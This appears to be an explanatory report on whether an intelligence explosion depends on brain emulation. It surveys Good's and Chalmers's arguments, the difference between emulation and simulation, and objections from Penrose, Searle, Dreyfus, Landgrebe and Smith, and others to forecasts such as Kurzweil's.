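# Does an intelligence explosion require brain emulation, or only some route to superhuman AI?

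## What an intelligence explosion and a brain emulation are

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise of machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of systems designs a more capable next one. A whole-brain emulation, or emulation, is a computer model that reproduces the inner workings of a brain at a chosen level of detail, not only its behaviour. Forecasters and critics disagree about whether an intelligence explosion depends on emulating a brain. Emulation can seem like a necessary first step because the two ideas so often appear together, in a scenario where someone copies a human brain into a computer and the copy or its faster successors build a more intelligent system, which then builds another.

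Some of the difference comes from how people arrive at dates. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has long forecast human-level machine intelligence by 2029, and his publisher repeats that date in introducing *The Singularity is Nearer*. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) observed that Kurzweil's forecast relies on a forecast of when engineers will be able to emulate an entire human brain. Anyone who thinks the brain is too intricate to copy on that schedule has a reason to doubt the date, and can easily come to doubt the whole idea of an intelligence explosion.

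Other writers do not treat brain emulation as essential. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Brain emulation is not on the list, though it could presumably be included under computers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* lists imitating the brain as one path, alongside approximating a formal model of perfect intelligence and writing a "seed" program that learns to improve itself. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes an explosion driven by feedback loops in AI software, chip technology and chip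 production, none of which involves scanning a brain.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate. His objection would stand even if emulation were easy.

Forecasters also use the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* estimates the brain's computing capacity and extrapolates processor speeds towards it. Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect a human-equivalent machine before hardware had caught up with the brain. He described a 1992 workshop where a minority put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand) of the brain's power. Another minority suspected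 that single neurons compute so much that the gap might be ten orders of magnitude. Vinge wrote that if the gap was that wide, the singularity might never come. This worry is about the amount of computation, and a machine could need as much computing power as a brain without sharing any of its design.

### Good's argument

In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) said that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. The most quoted version of the idea is in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better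 machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good added a proviso, which Vinge quotes and Chalmers leaves out, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Chalmers spells out the reasoning. Suppose people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine people can design. Because the machine is itself one that people can design, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, which is an even better designer, and to each machine after that. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

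The argument leaves open how big each improvement is and how long it takes, and much of the modern dispute is about those two questions. It also starts with a superhuman machine that already exists, without explaining where it came from. The step from "better than its designers" to "able to improve on itself" does assume, though, that the machine had designers, so the reasoning would fit less neatly if people had copied the machine from nature, neuron by neuron.

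Good wrote that people would need to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both" to design the first ultraintelligent machine. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought that man would probably construct it in his own image. He can fairly be counted among those who saw the brain as the route to such a machine. But understanding a brain is different from copying one, and his "or" allows that people might understand thought while knowing rather little about neurons. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and declined to guess on what principles, so even on his view the later machines may not resemble a brain.

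### Three senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has several meanings, and some of the disagreement over emulation comes from people using different ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has defended the explosion argument since the 1990s, sorted the meanings into schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

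Yudkowsky places Kurzweil in the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. The event horizon school, which is Vinge's, holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and that the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. The core claim of the intelligence explosion school, advocated by Good and Yudkowsky himself, is Good's feedback loop. In Yudkowsky's strong version, each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than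 one further improvement of similar size, much like a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing hardware) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. The event-horizon school holds that this can't be predicted. The forecaster is also assuming that hardware will keep improving at the old human pace after faster minds have taken over the work.

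The schools in this scheme overlap somewhat. Vinge described the singularity as a point at which people must discard their old models, but he also called superhuman intelligence its essence. He saw no reason why progress should not include the creation of even more intelligent entities in even less time, which is the same loop Good described.

Chalmers takes the core sense of "singularity" to be an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism. In this report, "technological singularity" likewise means the intelligence explosion and the break in history that it would bring, unless the context names a looser sense. A forecaster who dates the singularity by extending a trend towards copying brains is making a claim about accelerating change, and if the trend fails, Good's argument is unaffected.

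### Chalmers's levels and premises

Chalmers labeled three levels of intelligence so that opponents could attack a specific point in the argument. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument has three premises.

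- Equivalence: there will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought that "within years" would not be unreasonable. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He deliberately did not define it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then be close to empty.

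None of the premises mentions a brain. Chalmers uses emulation in his first argument for the equivalence premise, but any other good argument for human-level AI would support that premise just as well. The extension and amplification premises need their own support however the AI was made.

For simplicity, Chalmers assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems. Many people would dispute this, and he promises a version of the argument without it. He also stipulates that intelligence, for this purpose, consists of behaviour and dispositions to behave. Someone who believes that no computer could ever understand anything or be conscious can therefore accept his conclusion, since systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

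### Speed is a separate matter

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an accelerating cycle in which designers running on faster computers design still faster ones. In his usage, a computer that runs the same program twice as fast is not more intelligent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the speed explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a compact version of the idea in 1996.

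Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work that the designers put in. Machines reach human level and take over the designing. Two years later their speed doubles. They can now do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after it six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals form a series with a finite sum:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

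The first *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years in total. The tenth doubling, which leaves the machines running 1,024 times as fast as at the start, comes about a day and a half before the end of the four years. In theory, infinitely many more doublings fit into the remaining time.

Chalmers points out that no physical process could do this, and Yudkowsky did not defend the scenario as a forecast. He wrote in a mailing-list message (Yudkowsky 1998) that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback. He saw no justification for assuming that the doubling time would continue indefinitely or that the machines would have exactly human abilities. He also complained that the scenario included increases in speed but left out increases in intelligence.

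Throughout the series the machines get faster but no more intelligent. In 1993 Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether even a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce a single human insight. Chalmers combines the speed and intelligence explosions by supposing that each new machine is twice as fast as the last and also 10 per cent more intelligent. Ten generations would then multiply intelligence by about 2.6 in the same four years, though it is unclear how much such a number means. In principle, either explosion could happen without the other. Better hardware would make an emulated brain faster, but whether anything could make it more intelligent is a separate question.

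### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation", terms many people use interchangeably, following a 2008 framework by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation, given the same inputs and starting conditions as the original system, produces matching outputs by any means. An emulation produces them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

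Their example is a large language model (a program that learns the statistical patterns of text) trained on one person's diary. Such a model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory trace or report that there was none. A few volumes of text contain far less information than is needed to specify the state of the brain that wrote them, so many different inner workings are compatible with the same diary.

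Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for the least a model must have to count as an emulation. They treat faithfulness separately, as a measure of how closely the model's predictions match the biological original, so a model can count as an emulation without being a good one.

Most of the literature is less strict. Chalmers cites the same 2008 work but describes emulation as "close simulation", with enough internal detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. When Thorstad mentions the prospect of people living on as "digital simulations", he means uploads, which are copies of particular minds. "Whole-brain simulation" also generally means emulation in arguments about the singularity, but it helps to check whether the writer means a model that works the way the brain does or one that only reproduces its owner's behaviour.

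The diary model fails as a copy of its author, but that does not mean it fails as AI. Chalmers's behavioural measure requires human-level ability, not a particular person's childhood memories. The fact that a system does not work like a brain is therefore no objection by itself to its starting an intelligence explosion. The example does show a risk in learning from outputs, which is that the imitation may break down on cases unlike those in the record. Designing a machine better than any existing one is far outside the record, so this risk needs to be addressed. A low-quality emulation would face it too, because the risk concerns how well a system generalises.

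### Necessary, sufficient, or evidence

The question "Does an intelligence explosion require brain emulation?" tends to combine questions that have different answers, such as whether emulation is sufficient and whether it is necessary. A front-door key, for example, is sufficient for getting into a house if it works alone, and necessary if nobody can get in without it. It may be neither, because the front door may also be bolted from the inside while the back door is open. Seeing someone at an upstairs window is evidence that there is some way into the house, but not of which way.

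If emulation is necessary, every route to AI++ requires copying a brain, and one working alternative would refute the claim. If emulation is sufficient, a successful copy would set off the explosion with nothing further added. A faithful emulation of an ordinary person would be AI in Chalmers's sense, which would make the equivalence premise true, but it would not settle the extension and amplification premises.

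Emulation can also serve as evidence. If a computer could in principle run a working copy of a human brain, then some machine can have human-level intelligence, even if nobody ever builds the copy and the first such machine looks nothing like a brain. One can consistently hold that emulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intelligence explosion and still think it excellent evidence that human-level machine intelligence is possible.

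Different objections to emulation also weaken different claims. Showing that copying a human brain is a century away would undermine Kurzweil's date but barely affect the evidential argument, which assumes that a brain can be copied without assuming when. If the brain turned out not to be a mechanism at all, the evidential argument would be much weaker, but this still would not prove that no machine can match human abilities by other means.

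## The first premise: human-level AI, with emulation as one argument among several

Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise, which holds that there will be human-level AI within centuries, absent defeaters. The first is the emulation argument.

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
- If people emulate it, there will be AI.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

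Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and he sees nothing in biology or physics that would make the brain an exception.

The second line of argument is harder to defend. Chalmers argues that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and that simulating a machine's microphysics is one way of emulating it. This shows at most that emulation is possible in principle, since a particle-by-particle simulation of a brain might need more computing power than we will ever have. To argue that emulation will come "before long", he relies on the general progress of biology and computing. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suspected that the brain is too complex for people to emulate in time. In a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers answered him with what he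 called "seat-of-the-pants" estimates. He thought that by the end of this century people would probably be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. On that schedule, the emulation might not run until about 2300, which is still within the centuries that the premise allows.

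The third line is close to true by definition. An emulation behaves roughly like its original, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so a working emulation of an ordinary person counts as AI.

### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other, shorter argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can too, before long. Evolution had no foresight and no intelligence to start with, while engineers have both and so should be able to do it much faster. He then specifies that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck must now reject the first step, and the second becomes easier to accept.

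The evolutionary argument would be just as good if brain emulation turned out to be permanently out of reach. As Chalmers says in his reply, one sound argument for the equivalence premise is enough. Refuting the emulation argument therefore removes one support for the premise but doesn't show that the premise is false.

When he wrote that, however, doubts about the evolutionary argument had persuaded him to give it a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation. Emulation therefore matters more to his case than a simple count of arguments would suggest, though only as evidence that human-level AI is possible. Both arguments also assume that intelligence arises mechanically in nature, so an objection to that assumption would damage both.

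### Methods, and a lower starting point

Neither argument shows how AI will first arrive. Chalmers lists four methods:

- brain emulation, which simulates a brain neuron by neuron;
- artificial evolution, which breeds a population of AI systems through variation and selection;
- direct programming, in which people write the whole program from scratch, perhaps with a database of knowledge about the world;
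- machine learning, in which people build an initial system and a learning algorithm, and exposure to the right environment does the rest.

He doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out any of the other paths. He also conceded that every path had proved surprisingly difficult, and that a long series of pioneers had made optimistic predictions that were often not obviously unreasonable at the time. He wrote this in 2010, before most of the modern progress in machine learning.

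Experts disagreed sharply over how much emulation would contribute. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one choice. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, reports that no respondent among the 100 most cited authors in AI chose whole-brain emulation. Among people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 per cent chose it. Someone with either view of emulation could accept the equivalence premise.

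Chalmers adds that the recursive path need not start at the human level. Suppose a system is well below human level overall but can improve itself, or can design a somewhat more intelligent successor that can do the same. Repeating the process would eventually lead to human-level AI, then to AI+ and AI++. His theoretical example is AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote, and two years later he was still uneasy about how far implementation lagged behind theory. He thought humans were the clearest case of a system able to amplify intelligence, and it was not obvious to him that anything less intelligent could do it. If a less intelligent system can, its builders do not need to match or copy a human brain.

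### Gödel, physics and rules

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no machine can equal the human mind. The theorem is about formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. Any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statement of arithmetic. Lucas reasoned that a computer running a program corresponds to a formal system, so for any given computer there is a truth that it cannot prove but a human mathematician can see. A familiar reply is that the mathematician can see it only by assuming that the system is consistent, and nobody is in a position to know this about a system as complicated as a human brain.

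Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, also holds that the brain does not work by algorithm. He attributes this to quantum processes in the brain that, in his view, no ordinary computation can reproduce.

Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but he replies that even if they succeed, an intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to be a classical computer, or to compute at all. Penrose himself accepts that the brain is a mechanical system. If brains can use non-algorithmic physics, engineers may be able to build devices that use it too.

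The reply is fair, though it concedes a lot. If Penrose is right, machine learning and emulation fail on digital computers for the same reason, and AI researchers would need hardware that nobody yet knows how to design. But the Gödelian argument shows at most that people can do something a computer cannot. A computer might be unable to prove its own Gödel statement and still be better than any human at designing computers, which is the ability Good's argument depends on.

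Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, also used this line of thought against the later premises. He places ordinary computers at one level of computational power and humans at a higher one, and argues that a system at the lower level can never create one at the higher. AI would then never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the lower level. Nobody has shown that any human is near the top of that level, so it may have plenty of room for superintelligence. He also pointed out that the theorem behind the argument covers only what a computer can do with its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. An AI able to manipulate physical materials might assemble a device that does more than compute. And if humans do owe their intelligence to noncomputational processes in nature, engineers could presumably use those processes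 too.

Hubert Dreyfus made a more specific objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The leading AI programs of his day manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, and Dreyfus argued that human thinking does not work like that. Chalmers answers that Dreyfus can still accept that the brain is a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as neural networks do. On this reading, the objection would rule out direct programming with rules, which Chalmers thought unlikely to succeed anyway. It would leave emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning available, though people have sometimes treated Dreyfus as a critic of every method.

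### Behaviour without understanding

John Searle (1980) imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The rulebook is so good that people outside take the occupant for a fluent speaker, yet the occupant understands nothing. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a limited length and looks up the next one. It would pass as intelligent in conversation without thinking. On either view, an emulated brain might behave like the original yet have no mind.

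Chalmers disagrees, holding that a system which duplicates the brain's internal computational structure will also duplicate its consciousness and understanding. But the explosion argument does not depend on this, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. Suppose an unconscious emulation of a chip designer designs a better chip. The chip will work just as well as if a conscious person had designed it, and the emulation can then run on it. Whether the emulation is conscious matters a great deal for the separate decision of whether to upload oneself.

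Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) set the issue aside in a similar way in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They do not assume that intelligent machines will be conscious or have thoughts that are about things in the way human thoughts are. Since building AI in their sense requires neither, they conclude that objections like Searle's and Block's do not count against the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

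Some objections that sound like Searle's are about ability. Three contributors to the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's article feared that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield named understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. A system with no body and no culture might well perform worse, so defining intelligence as behaviour does not answer the objection. Chalmers replied that engineers can put an AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or can emulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment, though he accepted that the latter might take more resources than emulating the brain alone.

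The relevant form of Cartesian dualism also concerns ability. It holds that something nonphysical helps to steer the brain, so a perfect copy of the physical parts would behave differently from the original, or perhaps do nothing at all. The first step of the emulation argument would then be false. The evolutionary argument would also be in doubt, because evolution would not have produced intelligence by mechanical means alone. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this version. Even if consciousness does help to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to doubt that we could emulate its contribution. He does not regard the matter as settled, and he accepts that human-level AI may be impossible if nobody can emulate or artificially create the nonphysical processes. An opponent would also have to show that no machine could get the same results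 without those processes. A pocket calculator, for example, adds correctly without whatever goes on in a bookkeeper's mind.

### How much evolution proves

A different kind of doubt affects only the evolutionary argument. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that human beings were bound to find that evolution had produced them. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who asks how hard it is to produce will live on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Because of it, the fact that humans evolved may provide very little evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce.

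Whether it does depends on an unresolved problem in probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows the set-up but can see only their own room. The problem is to work out how likely heads is, given that your room number is 10 or lower.

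According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers there are, or all those of some relevant kind. Heads would certainly have put you in a low-numbered room and tails had only a 1 per cent chance of doing so, which gives

P(heads) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply many observers. Before you look at the number on the door, you should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. The low room number then cancels this out, so the chance of heads is one half.

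The self-indication assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers. If someone began by thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely, the assumption would lead them to favour easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000. No ordinary evidence about biology could overcome this, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to reach so strong a conclusion with so little observation. The assumption also has the startling result that anyone who gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it. Chalmers is still fairly sympathetic to the assumption.

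People who accept only the self-sampling assumption have to look for facts that the selection effect does not guarantee. It guarantees that each step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among human ancestors, but it gives no reason to expect any step to happen twice, as some apparently did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became impressively intelligent on separate branches. The steps from a simple nervous system to such animals therefore seem not to have required astonishing luck.

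This evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, so that step could have been lucky. An octopus brain might also work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence, much as a chess program cannot be scaled up into a general reasoner. No other species has reached the human level, although that may be because the first to do so takes over the niche.

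The timing of human evolution is evidence about how hard the later stages were. Shulman and Bostrom use a model by the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligence requires several "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would on average take longer than the planet's whole habitable lifetime. Among the rare planets that complete *n* such steps in time, the share that finish within a fraction *f* of the available time is roughly *fⁿ*. Earth seems to have about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so humans evolved after about four-fifths of the time had passed. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of the successful planets would have finished this early. With a hundred, only about two in ten billion would have. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and the model implies that at most one of them fell in the six million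 years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Humans took almost as long to evolve as Earth will stay habitable in total, and Carter concluded from this that intelligence probably fails to evolve on most planets like Earth. His conclusion is compatible with there being few hard steps, since a single one could be enough to make intelligence very rare.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not cripple the evolutionary argument, though on the self-sampling assumption the support for it is moderate at best. The argument still supports the general claim that producing intelligence is not extremely difficult, but concluding that engineers will succeed requires a separate reason for confidence in them.

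Someone could try to avoid that last step by rerunning evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, with about 10^25 neurons (roughly the total for all the world's animals), would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. (The simplest neuron model they describe seems to give about 10^34, so the lower figure may be too low.) The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16, and at the pace of improvement they assumed, a century would add only about 15 orders of magnitude. Shortcuts could greatly reduce the computation needed, since much of evolution's work went into things unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, but they could not say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* thought ten orders of magnitude might be saved just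 by using the standard method of training neural networks, which works out how to adjust all of a network's parameters together. Evolution has no such method, so a search that used it would look much more like machine learning than like evolution.

### Is human intelligence beyond mathematics?

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, attack the equivalence premise itself in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what Chalmers calls AI, is impossible for mathematical reasons, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They do not think engineers will ever match even a crow's general cognitive performance. The book first came out in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and a second version followed in 2024.

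Their argument, slightly condensed, has five steps.

- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system).
- Emulating a system's behaviour requires a mathematical model that can predict that behaviour.
- Nobody can build such a model for a complex system.
- The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
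- So AGI is impossible.

"Complex" is a technical term here. In a review of the book, Simon (2023) lists seven features of complex systems. For example, their parts and boundaries change over time, a supply of energy keeps them from settling down, and small differences in starting conditions can grow into large ones. The weather and the stock market are standard examples.

The first step claims that emulation is necessary, and the whole conclusion depends on this claim. Landgrebe and Smith say that they consider and reject the alternatives elsewhere in the book. If some other method could produce human-level intelligence, the remaining steps would show at most that emulation is impossible, and the argument for an intelligence explosion could rely on that method instead. Evolution is an awkward case for them because it produced both crows and people without modelling anything. They would presumably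 answer that whatever runs on a computer is a mathematical model, however it came about. They would then need to defend a different claim, that only a predictive model of a brain could do what a brain does.

Simon, a philosopher, thinks the argument fails even for emulation, because it confuses two purposes an emulation might serve. People build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though nobody can build one that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. A perfect copy of one person's brain would be like that exact prediction, but human-level AI needs only a model that behaves as brains generally do. He grants that the difference could matter for people who hope to upload themselves.

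He also questions whether humans deal with complex surroundings as well as Landgrebe and Smith's wider case requires. People cope with a hurricane by using rough approximations rather than perfect predictions, and the best approximations come from computers. If approximations are good enough for people, they should be good enough for a machine. And if the brain's complexity is what makes intelligence possible, he sees no clear reason why a digital system could not be complex in the same way. He suggests that neural networks in training already show several of the seven features, and that if no software qualifies, lab-grown clusters of living neurons surely would. Simon thanks GPT-4 and Claude, along with several human colleagues, for comments on a draft of the review. Useful comments on a philosophy paper fall far short of general intelligence, but they are some evidence against the claim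 in the book's chapter title "Why machines will not master human language".

The computer scientist William Rapaport makes a related objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He argues that Landgrebe and Smith show only that perfect models of the brain are impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that AI may not need a perfect model. This seems right, because their comparison with perpetual motion would require proof that every possible method fails, and they give reasons for pessimism about only one method.

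Another of Landgrebe and Smith's arguments bears on Chalmers's idea of starting below human level. They argue that a machine trying to build a better machine would need help from people, at least early on, and would have to communicate persuasively about a series of very complicated goals to get it. They think only an AGI could do that, so an explosion would require AGI first. They are surely right that an early self-improving system would depend on people for chips and electricity. But it might not have to persuade anyone, since the people who built it to improve itself would presumably be happy to help.

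The table sorts the objections by what each would block if it were sound. Only dualism might rule out every kind of machine, and only with extra assumptions. Landgrebe and Smith's argument comes closest to doing so, since it would rule out all software if emulation were the only route to human-level AI.

| Objection | What it would block | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Plotnitsky: the brain is too complex to emulate in time | Emulation only | Machine learning, direct programming and, unless evolution is too complex as well, artificial evolution |
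| Dreyfus: human thought does not follow explicit rules | Rule-based programming | Emulation, machine learning, artificial evolution |
| Lucas and Bringsjord: human minds exceed any computer | Digital computers that match humans in every respect | Machines that do more than compute, and perhaps computers that are better at design |
| Penrose: the brain uses non-algorithmic physics | Digital computers, whatever the method | Devices that use the same physics |
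| Searle and Block: behaviour is possible without understanding | None, because only behaviour matters | Every route |
| An emulation would not be conscious | None, because only behaviour matters | Every route |
| Cartesian dualism: something nonphysical steers behaviour | Every machine, if intelligence needs this ingredient and nobody can reproduce it | Machines that manage without the ingredient, if any can |
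| Shulman and Bostrom: observers always find that intelligence evolved | None, though it weakens the evidence from evolution | Every route |
| Landgrebe and Smith: nobody can model the brain mathematically | All software, if emulation is the only way to AGI, and otherwise emulation only | Machine learning and other methods, if emulation is not the only way |

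## Claims that the brain must be understood or copied first

Landgrebe and Smith say outright that emulation is the only way to build human-level AI. Most other writers who tie the singularity to the brain require less, though they are not always clear about how much less. Some think engineers must first learn the principles on which the brain works, and others think scientists must decipher the code its neurons use. The difference matters because engineers might be able to use a partial understanding of the brain, even though a partial copy probably wouldn't run.

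### What Kurzweil's date depends on

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains the best-known forecast of this kind. He estimated that reproducing the brain's functions would take about 10^16 calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. For the software, he extrapolated from the improving resolution of brain scanners and the growing number of detailed models of brain regions, and concluded that engineers would finish reverse-engineering the brain by the late 2020s. He predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029, and that the singularity would come in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in one year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

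Reverse-engineering a finished product means figuring out how it works. One of Kurzweil's examples is the engineer Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory system, which applies roughly the same sequence of transformations to sound that the brain does. Watts did not need to scan and copy individual neurons to build it. Kurzweil thought that functional models like this would need about a thousandth of the computing power of a copy of a particular person, for which he allowed about 10^19 calculations per second.

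Kurzweil wants both to build functional models of the brain and to copy particular people, and his 2029 date belongs to the first project, which is less demanding. Chalmers describes that date as an estimate of when people will be able to emulate an entire brain, which is right only if "emulate" includes building functional models. Kurzweil's interest in copying people is personal. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), his interest in future technology began with his father's death, and he is certain that his father will be back soon. He has described a person as "a mind file" with no backup. But a machine as intelligent as a person could be built even if restoring a particular person remained hopeless.

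### The neural code

The science journalist John Horgan attacked this kind of forecast in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), part of IEEE Spectrum's special issue on the singularity. He argued that scientists had not yet solved the neural code, the set of rules by which patterns of electrical pulses in the brain carry perceptions, memories and decisions.

A serious difficulty in working out the brain's principles from scans is that nobody knows how neurons encode information. Even if a scanner recorded every pulse from every neuron, the information might lie in the number of pulses per second, their exact timing, or the way thousands of neurons fire together, and the code might differ between regions. Until somebody knows the code, better scanners will only produce more data that nobody can interpret. Scanner resolution could therefore improve exactly as Kurzweil projected without anyone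 getting much closer to a working model.

In his contribution to Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), Horgan was cautiously optimistic that scientists would decipher the neural code within a few decades. He expected the solution to resemble quantum mechanics, which lets physicists predict and manipulate matter very precisely but leaves deep puzzles unresolved. A solved neural code might also leave people as baffled by consciousness as before. An engineer building a machine to design other machines could still manage with prediction and control.

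Koch and Tononi (2008), two neuroscientists who specialise in consciousness, wrote in the same issue as Horgan that people would eventually create artificial consciousness, though perhaps not in the way popular scenarios envision. Horgan was more scathing about the singularity as a whole in "Science Cult", an essay he wrote the following year, which Scientific American quotes as warning against "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". That charge has no bearing on whether the neural code is a real obstacle, though it may fairly describe some enthusiasts.

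### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain science, wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They accepted that hardware might keep improving quickly, but argued that running existing software faster would not make it more intelligent. In their view, more intelligent software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers had only begun to develop.

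They also thought that this understanding would become harder to get. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find in its neurons. They called the resulting slowdown the "complexity brake". If a theory treats all the neurons in a region as alike and they turn out to be of thirty kinds, scientists have to redo the theory, and each kind raises new questions. Later research gives this some support. In 2023, scientists at Allen's institute and their collaborators published an atlas of the mouse brain that distinguishes more than 5,000 types of cell.

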